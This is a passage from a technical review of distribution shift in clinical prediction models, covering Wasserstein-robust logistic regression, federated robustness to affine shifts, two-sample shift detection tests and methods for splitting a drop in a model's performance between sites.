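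In *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022) simulated a single feature that could only be −1 or 1 and trained a robust classifier that treated it as continuous. With 250 records, the worst-case distribution gave some probability to a feature value of 15,312. Guarding against such values shrank the estimated weight so much that its true value, 1, stayed outside the 15%–85% quantile range of the estimates at every sample size. Their method lets a categorical feature move only to its other possible values. The resulting training problem no longer reduces to a simple penalty on the weights, but they prove that it can be solved in polynomial time.

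### What too large a radius does

Hospital A might want a ball that is large enough to include the shifts it expects. With Euclidean distance and an unpenalised intercept, however, the best weights become exactly zero once ε reaches

p(1 − p) × (distance between the class means)

where p is the share of positives. This product is the steepest rate at which the average log-loss falls as the weights first move away from zero, so a larger ε makes any weight cost more than it gains.

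In the earlier example with 100 features and two equally common classes, the class means are 4 apart, so the limit is ε = 1. A translation of 0.1 in every feature also has length 1. A ball just large enough to include this translation therefore produces a classifier that predicts 50% for every case, with a log-loss of 0.69. After the same translation, the ordinary classifier has a log-loss of 0.22 and classifies 92.0% of cases correctly.

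A smaller radius helps a little. At ε of about 0.04, the weights are half their original size, which lowers the log-loss on the translated inputs from 0.22 to 0.19 but raises it on the original inputs from 0.06 to 0.09. Accuracy doesn't change in either case, because all the weights in this example shrink by the same factor and the boundary stays where it was. Robust training makes the classifier less confident without estimating or removing the offset.

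Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues saw the same collapse in a simulation with 10 features and 100 training records. At radii of 0.1 and above, the weights were close to zero and the log-loss was close to 0.69. They also allowed label changes, counting each as a distance of 1, which makes the worst case harsher than in the formula above. Larger radii still reduced the average loss among the worst-predicted records, because near-zero weights prevent confident errors.

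They had designed the radius to cover the gap between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. In another simulation, they looked for the radius at which the worst-case loss exceeded the actual test loss in 95% of runs. It was about 0.2 with 10 records, 0.02 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. Sampling error shrinks as A collects more records, but the offset of B's analyser does not, so a radius chosen to cover sampling error will usually be too small to cover the offset.

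The tests on real data also involved no shift between sites, because the training and test records came from the same collections. On three medical and radar datasets and three pairs of handwritten digits, the version with κ = 1 was 0.3 to 1 percentage point more accurate on test records than ordinary regularised regression. For instance, accuracy in separating 4s from 9s was 93.7% without a penalty, 94.6% with one and 95.1% with the robust method. Without a shift, these gains are evidence of less overfitting.

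### Features that differ in how likely they are to move

A ball of equal radius in all directions treats a patient's age as being as unreliable as a laboratory value. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, give each feature its own price. Moving numerical feature j by one unit costs γⱼ, changing categorical feature ℓ costs δ_ℓ, and labels cannot change. When all features are numerical, the penalty is

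ε × (largest value of |wⱼ|/γⱼ)

A feature that shifts easily has a low penalty for shifting, and this limits its weight more strictly. The motivating example is a survey that predicts the risk of homelessness. Rewording a question changes how people answer it, but not whether they become homeless.

To set the penalty for changing a feature, someone who knows the data states how sure they are that it will move by less than a given amount. For a numerical feature, the method assumes that the movement follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. If an analyst is 80% sure that a laboratory value will move by less than 0.4 standard deviations, the penalty is γ = −log(0.2)/0.4, or about 4 per standard deviation. For a categorical feature with three values and an 80% chance of staying the same, the penalty is log(8), or about 2.1.

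Sun and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets with between 132 and 12,960 records. For each combination of dataset and settings, they made 5,000 perturbed copies of the test data and measured AUC and calibration error on each. Compared with the method of Selvi and colleagues, which penalizes changes to every feature equally, the average AUC rose by up to 18% and the lowest AUC among the 5,000 copies by up to 48%. The average calibration error fell by up to 36% and the highest by up to 42%. These are the largest gains over many settings, so typical gains were smaller. The method helped little when the radius was very small and hurt performance when it was too large.

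Sun and colleagues drew a separate random movement, centred on zero, for every record, so their test sets contain noise rather than a common translation. Nine of the 13 datasets have only categorical features, for which translation is undefined. In the other four, a common translation of the numerical features would not have changed the AUC of any fixed logistic classifier.

Smaller weights are the right response to noise of this kind. In the example with 100 features, independent noise with variance v changes the best weight on each feature from 0.4 to 0.4/(1 + v). The Laplace noise in the example above has a variance of about 0.12, so the best weights are about 11% smaller. A common translation changes only the best intercept. The experiment therefore supports robust training when measurements become noisier or less reliable. It gives little evidence about robust training when an analyser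 reads high, or when a reworded question pushes most answers the same way.

The design favours the new method in two ways. Its penalties were set from the same probabilities that generated the perturbations, and the strength of the two rival methods was chosen by cross-validation on unperturbed data. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by generating more test sets with probabilities up to 0.2 away from the assumed ones, and they report that the advantage remained.

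The test noise was also larger than the ball was meant to cover. When each record is matched to its perturbed copy, the noise in every numerical feature has an average transport cost of 1 per record, regardless of the analyst's estimates, while the largest radius tested was 0.69. The gains thus seem to come from the general effect of smaller, better-distributed weights, and the worst-case guarantee probably did not apply to most of the test sets.

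### One affine shift for each client

A common shift needs an adversary who must move all of a site's records by the same rule. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, built such a method, FedRobust, for federated learning, in which many devices or hospitals train one model without sharing their data. They assume that client i records Λᵢx + δᵢ where a reference device would record x, and that labels stay the same. Phone cameras are their example, since each camera alters the brightness and contrast of all its pictures in its own way. With n clients, training solves

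min over the model of (1/n) Σᵢ max over Λᵢ, δᵢ of [client i's average loss on Λᵢx + δᵢ − λ‖Λᵢ − I‖² − λ‖δᵢ‖²]

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the price of a large shift. The algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Each client changes its Λᵢ and δᵢ by a small step that raises its own penalised loss.
2. It changes its copy of the model by a small step that lowers the loss.
3. After several rounds, the clients send their models to a central server, which averages them and returns the result.

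The Λᵢ and δᵢ never leave the clients, and nobody has to solve the inner maximisation fully before updating the model.

The penalty has a link to optimal transport. If moving a record costs half the squared distance, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the cheapest plan from the original inputs to the shifted ones costs at most

max{m, 1} × (‖Λ − I‖² + ‖δ‖²)

where m bounds the average squared size of the inputs in any one direction. For a pure translation the exact cost is ½‖δ‖², so the bound is at least twice too high. Their training objective is therefore a lower bound on one that charges for transport directly, and the adversary has less freedom than in the ball around the training records.

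For a logistic classifier, this restriction makes a large difference:

w·(Λx + δ) + b = (Λᵀw)·x + (b + w·δ)

Applying the classifier to shifted inputs gives the same result as applying another logistic classifier to the original inputs. If the original classifier has the lowest average log-loss on those inputs, any small affine shift raises the loss only to second order, just as a translation does.

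Reisizadeh and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across an image and cannot absorb an arbitrary affine map in this way. They divided 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 10 clients and applied a random affine shift to each client's images. At test time, they searched for the affine map that most worsened the trained network's performance and applied it to all the test images.

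FedRobust had the highest accuracy in most comparisons across three network designs, beating ordinary federated averaging by as much as 54%. It also beat two methods that train on separately perturbed images, and it trained four times as fast as the stronger one. Results were similar on the MNIST handwritten digits. On test images that were each perturbed separately, FedRobust roughly matched those two methods in almost all cases.

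FedRobust had a larger perturbation budget in training than the other robust methods, which could explain part of its advantage under affine shifts. The other methods trained against perturbations of 5% of an image's average length. For FedRobust, the experimenters chose λ so that the squared size of the shift came closest to 10% of the average squared length, or about 32% of the length for a pure translation.

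The direction of the shift also changed between training and testing. The random matrices in training moved an image by about 1% of its length. A test matrix with ‖Λ − I‖ = 0.4 is slightly smaller in that norm, but it can act entirely in one direction and move an image by up to 40% of its length. The large losses of ordinary training thus show how much damage an affine shift can do, but there is no reason to expect an actual camera to produce the worst one.

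### Choosing the whole map of the worst case

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, go back to an adversary who may choose any distribution, but they ask how to find the worst one efficiently. The adversary maximises the average loss minus λ times the squared W₂ distance from the training data. This problem splits into one for each record, which should move from x to the x' that maximises

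loss at x' − λ‖x' − x‖²

For a binary logistic classifier, the curvature of the log-loss in the input is at most ‖w‖²/4, so gradient ascent with small steps finds the maximizing x' whenever λ is above ‖w‖²/8. For a neural network, it may stop at a local maximum.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the best map is cyclically monotone, meaning that exchanging destinations among the records cannot reduce the total squared distance. Moving each record uphill independently can violate this condition and waste part of the adversary's budget. One of their remedies moves a record to a destination found for another record if that destination is better. The other represents the whole map with a neural network that satisfies the condition by design.

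They tested the second remedy on logistic regression with ten classes. An existing image network turned each CIFAR-10 photograph into 512 features, and the test moved each photograph's features separately, in a harmful direction, by up to 8% of the features' average length. The constrained map gave slightly lower error than the unconstrained one for most sizes of perturbation, and the two were equal at the largest. The difference was clearest without any perturbation, where only training with the unconstrained map noticeably raised the error. The better model of the adversary thus helped mainly by avoiding this increase in error from robust training. The labels stayed fixed and each photograph's features moved separately, so this experiment again does not test a common offset.

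### Common algorithms under strict covariate shift

All the experiments so far shifted the records' inputs but kept their labels. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, kept P(y|x) fixed instead. They trained five common algorithms on 20,000 simulated records with standard normal inputs, then tested them on 20,000 records from the same distribution and 20,000 from a translated, stretched or rotated one. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each algorithm lost.

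| Shift | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, mean moved to (3, 0) | 8.72% | 0.11% |
| Two inputs, moved, stretched and rotated | 35.10% | 2.07% |
| Four inputs, nearly linear rule, mean moved | 0.24% | 4.41% |
| Four inputs, wave-shaped rule, mean moved | 0.40% | 14.42% |

A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees. It lost the smallest share of its accuracy in eleven of the twelve two-input experiments, but in the third row it lost much more than logistic regression.

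The first row can be checked by hand. The true boundary between the classes slopes where x₁ is negative and is flat, at x₂ = 0, where x₁ is positive. A logistic classifier has to fit one straight line to both halves, roughly x₂ = 0.1 − 0.125x₁. That line works well near the origin, but at x₁ = 3 it is at x₂ = −0.28, and about 11% of the records lie between it and the true boundary. These misclassified records account for nearly all of the observed loss. A forest extends the pattern at the edge of its training data outwards unchanged, which happens to be correct here because the true boundary is flat.

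With four inputs and a nearly linear rule, the straight line extrapolates well and the forest's constant extension is wrong. Bayram and Ahmed attribute the forest's weaker results to its use of a random subset of the inputs at each split. Extrapolation seems a simpler explanation, and it also accounts for the two-input results. In the last row, logistic regression lost little accuracy because it was only 50.0% accurate before the shift, compared with 49.8% after it.

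They also divided the test records by density ratio. The algorithms were usually more accurate where the ratio was at most 1 than where it was higher. In one experiment with four inputs, where the shift stretched the inputs, the random forest classified 93% of records correctly in the first region and 70% in the second. This fits the theory that errors under strict covariate shift come from places where the source had few records.

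The comparison is limited partly because every algorithm ran with its default settings. The labels also seem to contain no randomness. The forest classified 99.9% of records correctly in the first shifted test, but labels drawn at the stated probabilities would have limited accuracy to about 93%. The two-input results do not match the stated rules either. Accuracy before any shift should depend only on the rule, but logistic regression scored about 97% in the first six experiments and 82% in the last six, although both groups supposedly used the same two rules. Comparisons between simple and complex rules with two inputs are therefore unreliable.

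### From imposed shifts to real sites

Bayram and Ahmed could check the straight line because they had created the shift themselves. They knew the true boundary and that P(y|x) had stayed fixed, and they could change one thing at a time. At a real hospital, several things change together and the true risks are unknown, so a drop in accuracy seldom has such a clear cause. Imposed shifts are good for testing how a given change affects a classifier, and whether a correction works when its assumptions hold.

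Experiments with imposed shifts cannot show which changes hospitals encounter. Experimenters also tend to train and test against the same kind of shift, which favours the method they designed for it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues provide an unusual check because they tested the same deep networks on both imposed and natural shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are later collections of new photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The method with the constrained map, shown in the last column, did best of the robust methods on both.

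| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-case perturbations | 14.8% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10, mild blur, noise and similar damage | 91.5% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, severe damage of the same kinds | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 87.1% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 83.1% | 80.1% |

Robust training gained 43 percentage points against worst-case perturbations but did worse than ordinary training on both natural shifts. It also lost more accuracy from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, 8.8 points compared with 6.0 for ordinary training, so its lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the result. Ordinary training beat all the robust methods on these collections, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues emphasise, correctly, that their methods beat the other robust ones. The size of the shift matters too, since robust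 training helped on damaged images only when the damage was severe.

This result may not carry over to a logistic model of patient risk, because the experiments tested deep networks on new photographs rather than on data from new hospitals. It does show that success against the worst case is weak evidence that a model will handle an ordinary change of site.

Experimenters can make imposed shifts more realistic by basing their size and direction on measurements, such as the creatinine offsets of 0.24 and 0.11 mg/dL described earlier for two American cohorts. If uncorrected, offsets of these sizes would multiply the odds of death that hospital A's model predicts for every patient by 1.62 and 1.25, respectively.

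## Measuring the shift between two sites from samples

Hospital B can compare its readings with Hospital A's long before it knows the outcomes. A two-sample test estimates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these do. A distance computed from the samples estimates how far apart the two hospitals' distributions are.

### Tests on single features

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. For every value z, it computes the share of each hospital's readings that are at or below z, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose A's creatinine readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 mg/dL, and B's have the same distribution shifted up by 0.3 mg/dL. The largest gap is then 0.38, which is significant at the 5% level with about 25 readings from each hospital.

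With many features, some tests will be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction limits these false alarms by counting a shift as detected only if at least one of K tests has a p-value below 0.05/K. Detecting a shift this way takes many records when the shift is spread thinly over many features. If the means of 100 independent standard normal features each rise by 0.1, separate tests need about 210 records from each site for an even chance of detecting the shift. A single test along the direction of the shift would need about 8, but nobody knows that direction in advance.

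Single-feature tests also miss changes in how features vary together. If age and creatinine are correlated at hospital A but not at hospital B, and each has the same distribution at both, these tests can't detect the difference, however many records there are.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. With a kernel K that measures the similarity of two inputs, m source records xᵢ and n target records x'ⱼ, the usual estimate is

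MMD² = Σᵢ≠ⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(m(m − 1)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ K(x'ᵢ, x'ⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ K(xᵢ, x'ⱼ)/(mn)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the average similarities within each site, minus twice the average similarity between sites. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the site labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large as the original. Kernel mean matching, described earlier, chooses weights that make the MMD small.

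A common kernel is exp(−‖x − x'‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With this kernel the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so a large enough sample reveals a changed correlation too. For d independent standard normal features and a translation δ,

MMD² = 2(1 + 4/σ)^(−d/2) · [1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/(σ + 4))]

The MMD therefore depends on the length of the translation but not on its direction. It also levels off for large translations, whereas the Wasserstein distance keeps growing.

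### A classifier that tells the sites apart

The classifier used earlier to estimate density ratios can also test whether the two sites' distributions differ. The analyst trains it on half the data to separate source from target records, then checks whether its accuracy on the other half beats chance. For two standard normal distributions that differ by a translation δ, the best possible accuracy is Φ(‖δ‖/2), or 69% for a translation of length 1.

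A classifier has to learn the direction of the shift from data. With 100 features and 50 training records from each site, a simple classifier based on the difference in means would reach about 59% accuracy, which is not significantly above chance on 100 held-out records. With 1,000 training records from each site, it would reach about 68%. A classifier can detect changes in correlation only if its form can represent them, which a linear classifier usually cannot do.

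### Sinkhorn estimates of the Wasserstein distance

The estimated Wasserstein distance between two samples is far too large when there are many features, as the example of two identical hospitals with an apparent distance of 11 showed. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts half the regularised cost of transporting each sample to itself:

W_ε(A, B) − ½W_ε(A, A) − ½W_ε(B, B)

This removes the bias from the entropy penalty. It does little to reduce sampling error when ε is small, because transporting a sample to itself can leave every record in place.

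*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* corrects for sampling error by splitting each site's sample into independent halves, A₁ and A₂, B₁ and B₂:

√|½W(A₁, B₁)² + ½W(A₂, B₂)² − ½W(A₁, A₂)² − ½W(B₁, B₂)²|

The last two terms measure how far apart two samples from the same site appear to be. The distances are squared because a translation of length 2 raises an apparent W₂ of 11 only to about 11.2, but raises its square by about 4, and the square root of 4 is the length of the translation. In simulations with 70 features, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance. Because of the absolute value, the estimate will usually be slightly above zero even when the sites are identical.

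### Which tests detect a shift

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared such tests on the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, or by changing pixels to mislead a classifier. In other experiments they removed images of one class. They repeated each test on five random splits of the data, with samples of 10 to 10,000 test images.

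They also ran the tests on shorter summaries of the images, such as the class probabilities from an ordinary label classifier or the output of an untrained autoencoder, a network that compresses its input. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature tests, pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
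| Single-feature tests, label classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Site classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Despite the Bonferroni correction, single-feature tests did about as well as the MMD. The label classifier's outputs worked best overall, and a hospital that uses a model already has them. Tests on these outputs detected large shifts more than half the time with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to do the same for small shifts. Even with 10,000 images, they detected the faintest noise in only 10% of cases.

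*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced three of the methods, and its detection rates differed from the original ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, single-feature tests on pixels or on random combinations of pixels detected none of 15 adversarial shifts, and the MMD detected one. Adversarial shifts are the most damaging for their size, but they barely change the distribution of any one pixel. In the original study, tests on the label classifier's outputs detected 83% of adversarial shifts at the same sample size, averaged over both collections.

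The site classifier did much better in a later comparison. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) used retinal photographs from diabetes screening, with all patients in the source and only one subgroup in the target. The table gives detection rates with 100 test images from each.

| Patients or images in the target | Site classifier | MMD with a learned kernel |
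|---|---|---|
| Lowest accepted image quality | 100% | 22% |
| Patients with additional diseases | 100% | 80% |
| Women | 78% | 6% |
| One ethnic group | 99% | 80% |

The MMD test used smaller images to reduce computation. Giving the site classifier equally small images made a large difference only for sex, where its detection rate fell to 8%.

The two studies count records differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Rabanser and colleagues trained the site classifier on half of the small sample. Koch and colleagues trained theirs beforehand on up to 78,126 source images from a separate part of the collection, and counted only the test images. Even with 1% of the training images, their classifier detected 72% of the shifts in image quality. A hospital with 100 patients in total should still expect results closer to those of Rabanser and colleagues.

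*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) combines MMD on image features with tests on the label classifier's outputs. It leaves out the site classifier, which would require training another model for each comparison.

### Equal distances with opposite consequences

Suppose A's records have two independent standard normal features, and A's model has learned the true logit, 2x₁, exactly. Its accuracy at A is 77.8%. The table shows three changes at B.

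| Change at B | Wasserstein distance | Best site classifier | Accuracy of A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument adds 1 to x₁ | 1 | 69% | 64.0% |
| Instrument adds 1 to x₂ | 1 | 69% | 77.8% |
| Patients' true x₁ is higher by 1 | 1 | 69% | 84.1% |

The MMD is also the same in every row. The first translation is parallel to the model's weights and multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 7.4. The second is perpendicular to the weights, so it changes no prediction. In the third row, the predictions change but remain correct, and accuracy rises because fewer patients are near the threshold.

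A test on the model's outputs would rightly ignore the second change. Like any test without labels, it cannot distinguish the first change from the third. It would also miss a strict covariate shift in a feature that the model should use but doesn't, even if that shift changed the patients' true risks.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real images too. In COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects, they used views from one side as the source and views from the other as the target. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. Even the standard split of MNIST into training and test sets showed a significant shift, partly because the sixes lean at slightly different angles.

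One suggested way to judge whether the shift harms the model is to label the records that the site classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then check the model on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the records. Because these records are chosen to be unusual, the model's accuracy on them may differ from its accuracy on the whole target.

Significance is even less informative with large samples, because a test with enough data will detect any difference, however trivial. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) proposes testing whether two datasets are close enough, rather than identical, using a distance based on the MMD. Such a test can ignore trivial differences, but any tolerance set on the distance in the table above would pass or fail all three rows together.

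Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a similar contrast between hospitals. They applied a fixed tumour classifier to tissue images from five sites. Three sites that shared a scanner formed the reference, and the other two each used a different scanner. At each of these two sites, the MMD and Wasserstein distance were about 25 times as large as for batches drawn from the reference, but the AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. By Mahalanobis distance, the site where the AUC rose was about twice as far from the reference as the site where it fell.

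They propose monitoring the model's confidence, measured as twice the average distance of its predicted probabilities from 0.5. Confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the site where performance dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. Each site supplied 20 overlapping batches, but the evidence still comes from only two sites. A measurement shift can easily make confidence misleading. In the first row of the table above, confidence rises from 0.56 to 0.68 while accuracy falls from 77.8% to 64.0%.

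### TRACE and the replacement of a model

*TRACE* puts a distance between samples to a different use. Suppose A replaces its model with one trained on B's labelled data. How much will the average loss on A's own patients change? The bound follows a path from the old model's source loss to the new model's:

1. The first step goes from the old model's true loss on the source to its loss on the source training sample. The gap shows how much it overfits.
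2. The second goes to the new model's loss on the target training sample.
3. The third goes to the new model's true loss on the target, which shows how much the new model overfits.
4. The last goes to the new model's true loss on the source. This is the covariate shift penalty.

The absolute change in source loss is at most the sum of the four gaps. The second gap mixes a change of data with a change of model, so *TRACE* splits it in two by evaluating the old model on the target sample.

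The overfitting gaps can be estimated from held-out records. The model-change part is at most a constant times the average distance between the two models' outputs on the same target records. The duality bound applies to the two shift terms, with the 99th percentile of the gradient norms and a Sinkhorn divergence between image features as the substitutes mentioned earlier. An MMD version replaces the Lipschitz constant with the norm of a function fitted to the observed losses.

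The bound holds only if the 99th percentile is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. That constant is the largest gradient norm anywhere, so the 99th percentile will normally be too small. The Sinkhorn divergence also uses squared distances, so it estimates W₂² instead of W₁. For a translation of 0.1, it would be about 0.01, ten times too small, unless the software takes a square root.

On simulated data with two features, the rank correlation between a simplified score and the true change was 0.98 in one design and 0.76 to 0.82 in the other. The full bound was very loose. In the runs the paper lists, the transport version was 34 to 131 times the true change.

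The larger experiments used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. In the first, a classifier trained on photographs then learned from small batches of labelled paintings. One policy chose batches that minimised the Wasserstein distance from the photographs, and the other minimised the MMD. The table shows the results after 50 and 250 labels.

| Policy | Labels | Change in model outputs | Change in error on photographs (percentage points) |
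|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 50 | 42.2 | 5.8 |
| Wasserstein | 250 | 44.7 | 5.1 |
| MMD | 50 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| MMD | 250 | 66.6 | 4.5 |

The MMD policy changed the error on photographs less than the Wasserstein policy did in all five rounds. After 150 labels, the MMD policy's outputs had changed more than the Wasserstein policy's had at any point, but its error had changed by only 2.2 points. *TRACE* nevertheless presents the jump from 27.8 to 66.6 as a warning of instability that the falling MMD had hidden.

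The second experiment tested a score for deciding whether to release a new model. It used 20 candidates, all fine-tuned on sketches, and counted the 11 that raised the loss on photographs by more than 0.13 as harmful. The score ranked every harmful candidate above every safe one, for an AUC of 1.000. A simple baseline, the average of the model's highest class probability, reached 0.980, which means it misordered about two of the 99 pairs of harmful and safe candidates. At a threshold of 0.23, both methods scored 0.984.

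The measured shift was nearly the same for all 20 candidates, so the score effectively measured only the change in outputs. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that models which change more on target data also change more on source data. It does not test whether the distance between the sites helps predict harm.

### A translated mean in ridge regression

*TRACE* also works through a case with an exact answer. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty λ‖w‖² on the weights. The source inputs are standard normal, the target inputs are the same but translated by μ, and in both the outcome is w*·x plus noise. There is no intercept. With one input, the weights learned from the source and the target are

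w_source = w*/(1 + λ)

w_target = w*(1 + μ²)/(1 + μ² + λ)

Apart from the noise variance, a model's squared error on the source is (w − w*)². With λ = 1 and w* = 1, the source model has a weight of 0.5 and an error of 0.25. Replacing it with the target model has these effects:

| Translation μ | Weight of the target model | Change in source error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5006 | −0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.5025 | −0.0025 |
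| 0.2 | 0.5098 | −0.0097 |

Doubling the translation roughly quadruples the change, so the change is quadratic in the shift. *TRACE* describes it as linear and concludes that its bound, which is also linear, has the right scaling. The paper's Appendix D contradicts this. It first derives that the difference between the two sets of weights is of order ‖μ‖², then treats the same difference as linear when it calculates the change in error. Keeping the quadratic term gives, for small shifts,

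change in source error ≈ −2λ²(μ·w*)²/(1 + λ)³

The covariate shift penalty in the bound is L‖μ‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If L were 1, the penalty would be 40 times the true change at μ = 0.1 and 400 times at μ = 0.01, so the bound becomes looser relative to the true change as the shift shrinks.

The direction of a translation also matters when there are several inputs. A translation at right angles to w* changes neither the weights nor the source error, but its penalty is the same as for any other translation of that length.

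The source error falls in this example because translated inputs are larger on average, so the penalty shrinks the weight less. With an unpenalised intercept, the source error rises by 0.0025 instead, because both models have a weight of 0.5 but the target model also learns an intercept of 0.05.

### Measuring covariate and concept shift together

Earlier theory measures concept shift as the average difference between P(y|x) and P'(y|x) at the same x. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* points out that this average is undefined where only one site has records. If A's readings lie between 0 and 1 and B's between 0.3 and 1.3, A's data don't define the risk for a reading of 1.2, so the average could take many values.

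The paper compares matched pairs of inputs instead. Covariate shift is the entropic transport cost between the two input distributions, and the optimal plan supplies the pairs. For a yes-or-no outcome, concept shift is the average over these pairs of

|P(y = 1 | x) − P'(y = 1 | x')|

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) keeps this definition. The entropy penalty makes the plan unique, so the measure has a single value even when the two sites' readings do not overlap.

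However, this definition can reverse the usual labels of covariate shift and concept shift. Suppose all of A's patients have a creatinine reading of 1.5 and all of B's have 1.8, so every plan pairs 1.5 with 1.8. If B's analyser reads 0.3 too high, the risk is 11.9% on both sides of each pair and the measured concept shift is zero, although P(y|x) has changed at a fixed reading. If B's patients are actually sicker, the risks are 11.9% and 19.8% and the measured concept shift is 0.079, although this is strict covariate shift.

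Estimating the covariate part requires only inputs, but estimating the concept part also requires outcomes from both sites, because the estimator averages the differences between the observed outcomes of matched records. Chance differences between outcomes inflate this average. If both records in every pair have a risk of 11.9%, their outcomes differ 21% of the time, so the estimate is about 0.21 when the true value is zero. With risks of 11.9% and 19.8%, the estimate is about 0.27. The 2026 paper proves that this bias disappears if the input determines the outcome and is otherwise bounded by the unavoidable prediction error, which can be large for a rare outcome such as death.

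The 2026 paper tested the resulting error bound on enzyme stability data, with 60 enzyme families as the source and 120 others as separate targets. The bound was generally slightly above the actual error, and much of the bound came from concept shift. It also followed the error closely during training on coloured handwritten digits. It was looser for pictures in different artistic styles, but still followed the error's trend within each run.

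All these bounds used labels from the target. A hospital with enough outcomes to estimate the concept part can also calculate its model's error directly, without a transport plan or a Lipschitz constant.

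## Observed failures of classifiers moved between sites

Once hospital B has recorded enough outcomes, it can measure how much worse hospital A's model does on its patients. The size of the drop doesn't show whether B has a different mix of patients, a different relation between inputs and outcomes, or both. To find out, researchers split the drop into a part due to the change in P(x) and a part due to the change in P(y|x).

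### Splitting a drop in performance

Let R(x) be the model's expected loss for a patient with input x at A, and R'(x) the same quantity at B. Comparing them makes sense only at inputs that occur at both hospitals. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore define a common distribution C, which gives most weight to inputs that are frequent at both:

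C(x) ∝ P(x)P'(x) / (P(x) + P'(x))

The rise in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

E_T[R'] − E_S[R] = (E_C[R] − E_S[R]) + E_C[R' − R] + (E_T[R'] − E_C[R'])

The middle term compares the hospitals at the same inputs, so it is the part due to differences in P(y|x). The other two are due to differences in P(x). The first term is large if the cases both hospitals share are harder than A's average case. The last term is large if the model does badly on cases common at B but rare or absent at A.

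Estimating the terms requires outcomes from both hospitals, as well as the site classifier described earlier, which gives each record a probability q(x) of coming from B. If the two samples are the same size, records from A are weighted in proportion to q(x) and records from B in proportion to 1 − q(x). These weights can't exceed 1 before rescaling, so they are more stable than density ratios. If the hospitals' patients barely overlap, however, C covers few of them, and the middle term applies only to those few.

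For example, suppose half of site A's patients have a creatinine reading of 1.5 and half have 1.8, and A's model is correct. At site B, half the patients have a reading of 1.8 and half have 2.1, so 1.8 is the only reading the sites share.

| Part of the rise in average log-loss | B's analyser reads 0.3 high | B's patients have 0.3 more creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| From A's patients to the shared reading | +0.066 | +0.066 |
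| Different risk at the shared reading | −0.110 | 0 |
| From the shared reading to B's patients | +0.071 | +0.061 |
| Total | +0.027 | +0.127 |

With the faulty analyser, the two P(x) terms add up to five times the total, and the P(y|x) term is negative. At a reading of 1.8, the true risk for B's patients is 11.9% instead of 19.8%, and outcomes are more predictable for low-risk patients, even when the predictions are too high. A measurement shift can therefore produce a drop that the method assigns entirely to P(x). In the last column, A's model is right about every patient, so retraining could not reduce the 0.127.

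Cai and colleagues checked the method on American census data, using shifts whose cause they knew. A model trained in West Virginia to predict employment was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. They had left education out of the model's inputs. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(y|x), and a model that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland.

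In another test, a model trained on people aged 25 or younger was applied to everyone. Most of the loss was in the last term, which covers cases missing from the training data. When the training data merely had too many young people, the first term was larger.

### Tissue images, readmission and insurance

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, split the drop in performance differently. They calculate the effect of changing P(x) both before and after changing P(y|x), then average the two effects, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. Their method weights source records to imitate each combination of distributions, so the source data must cover the whole range of the target data.

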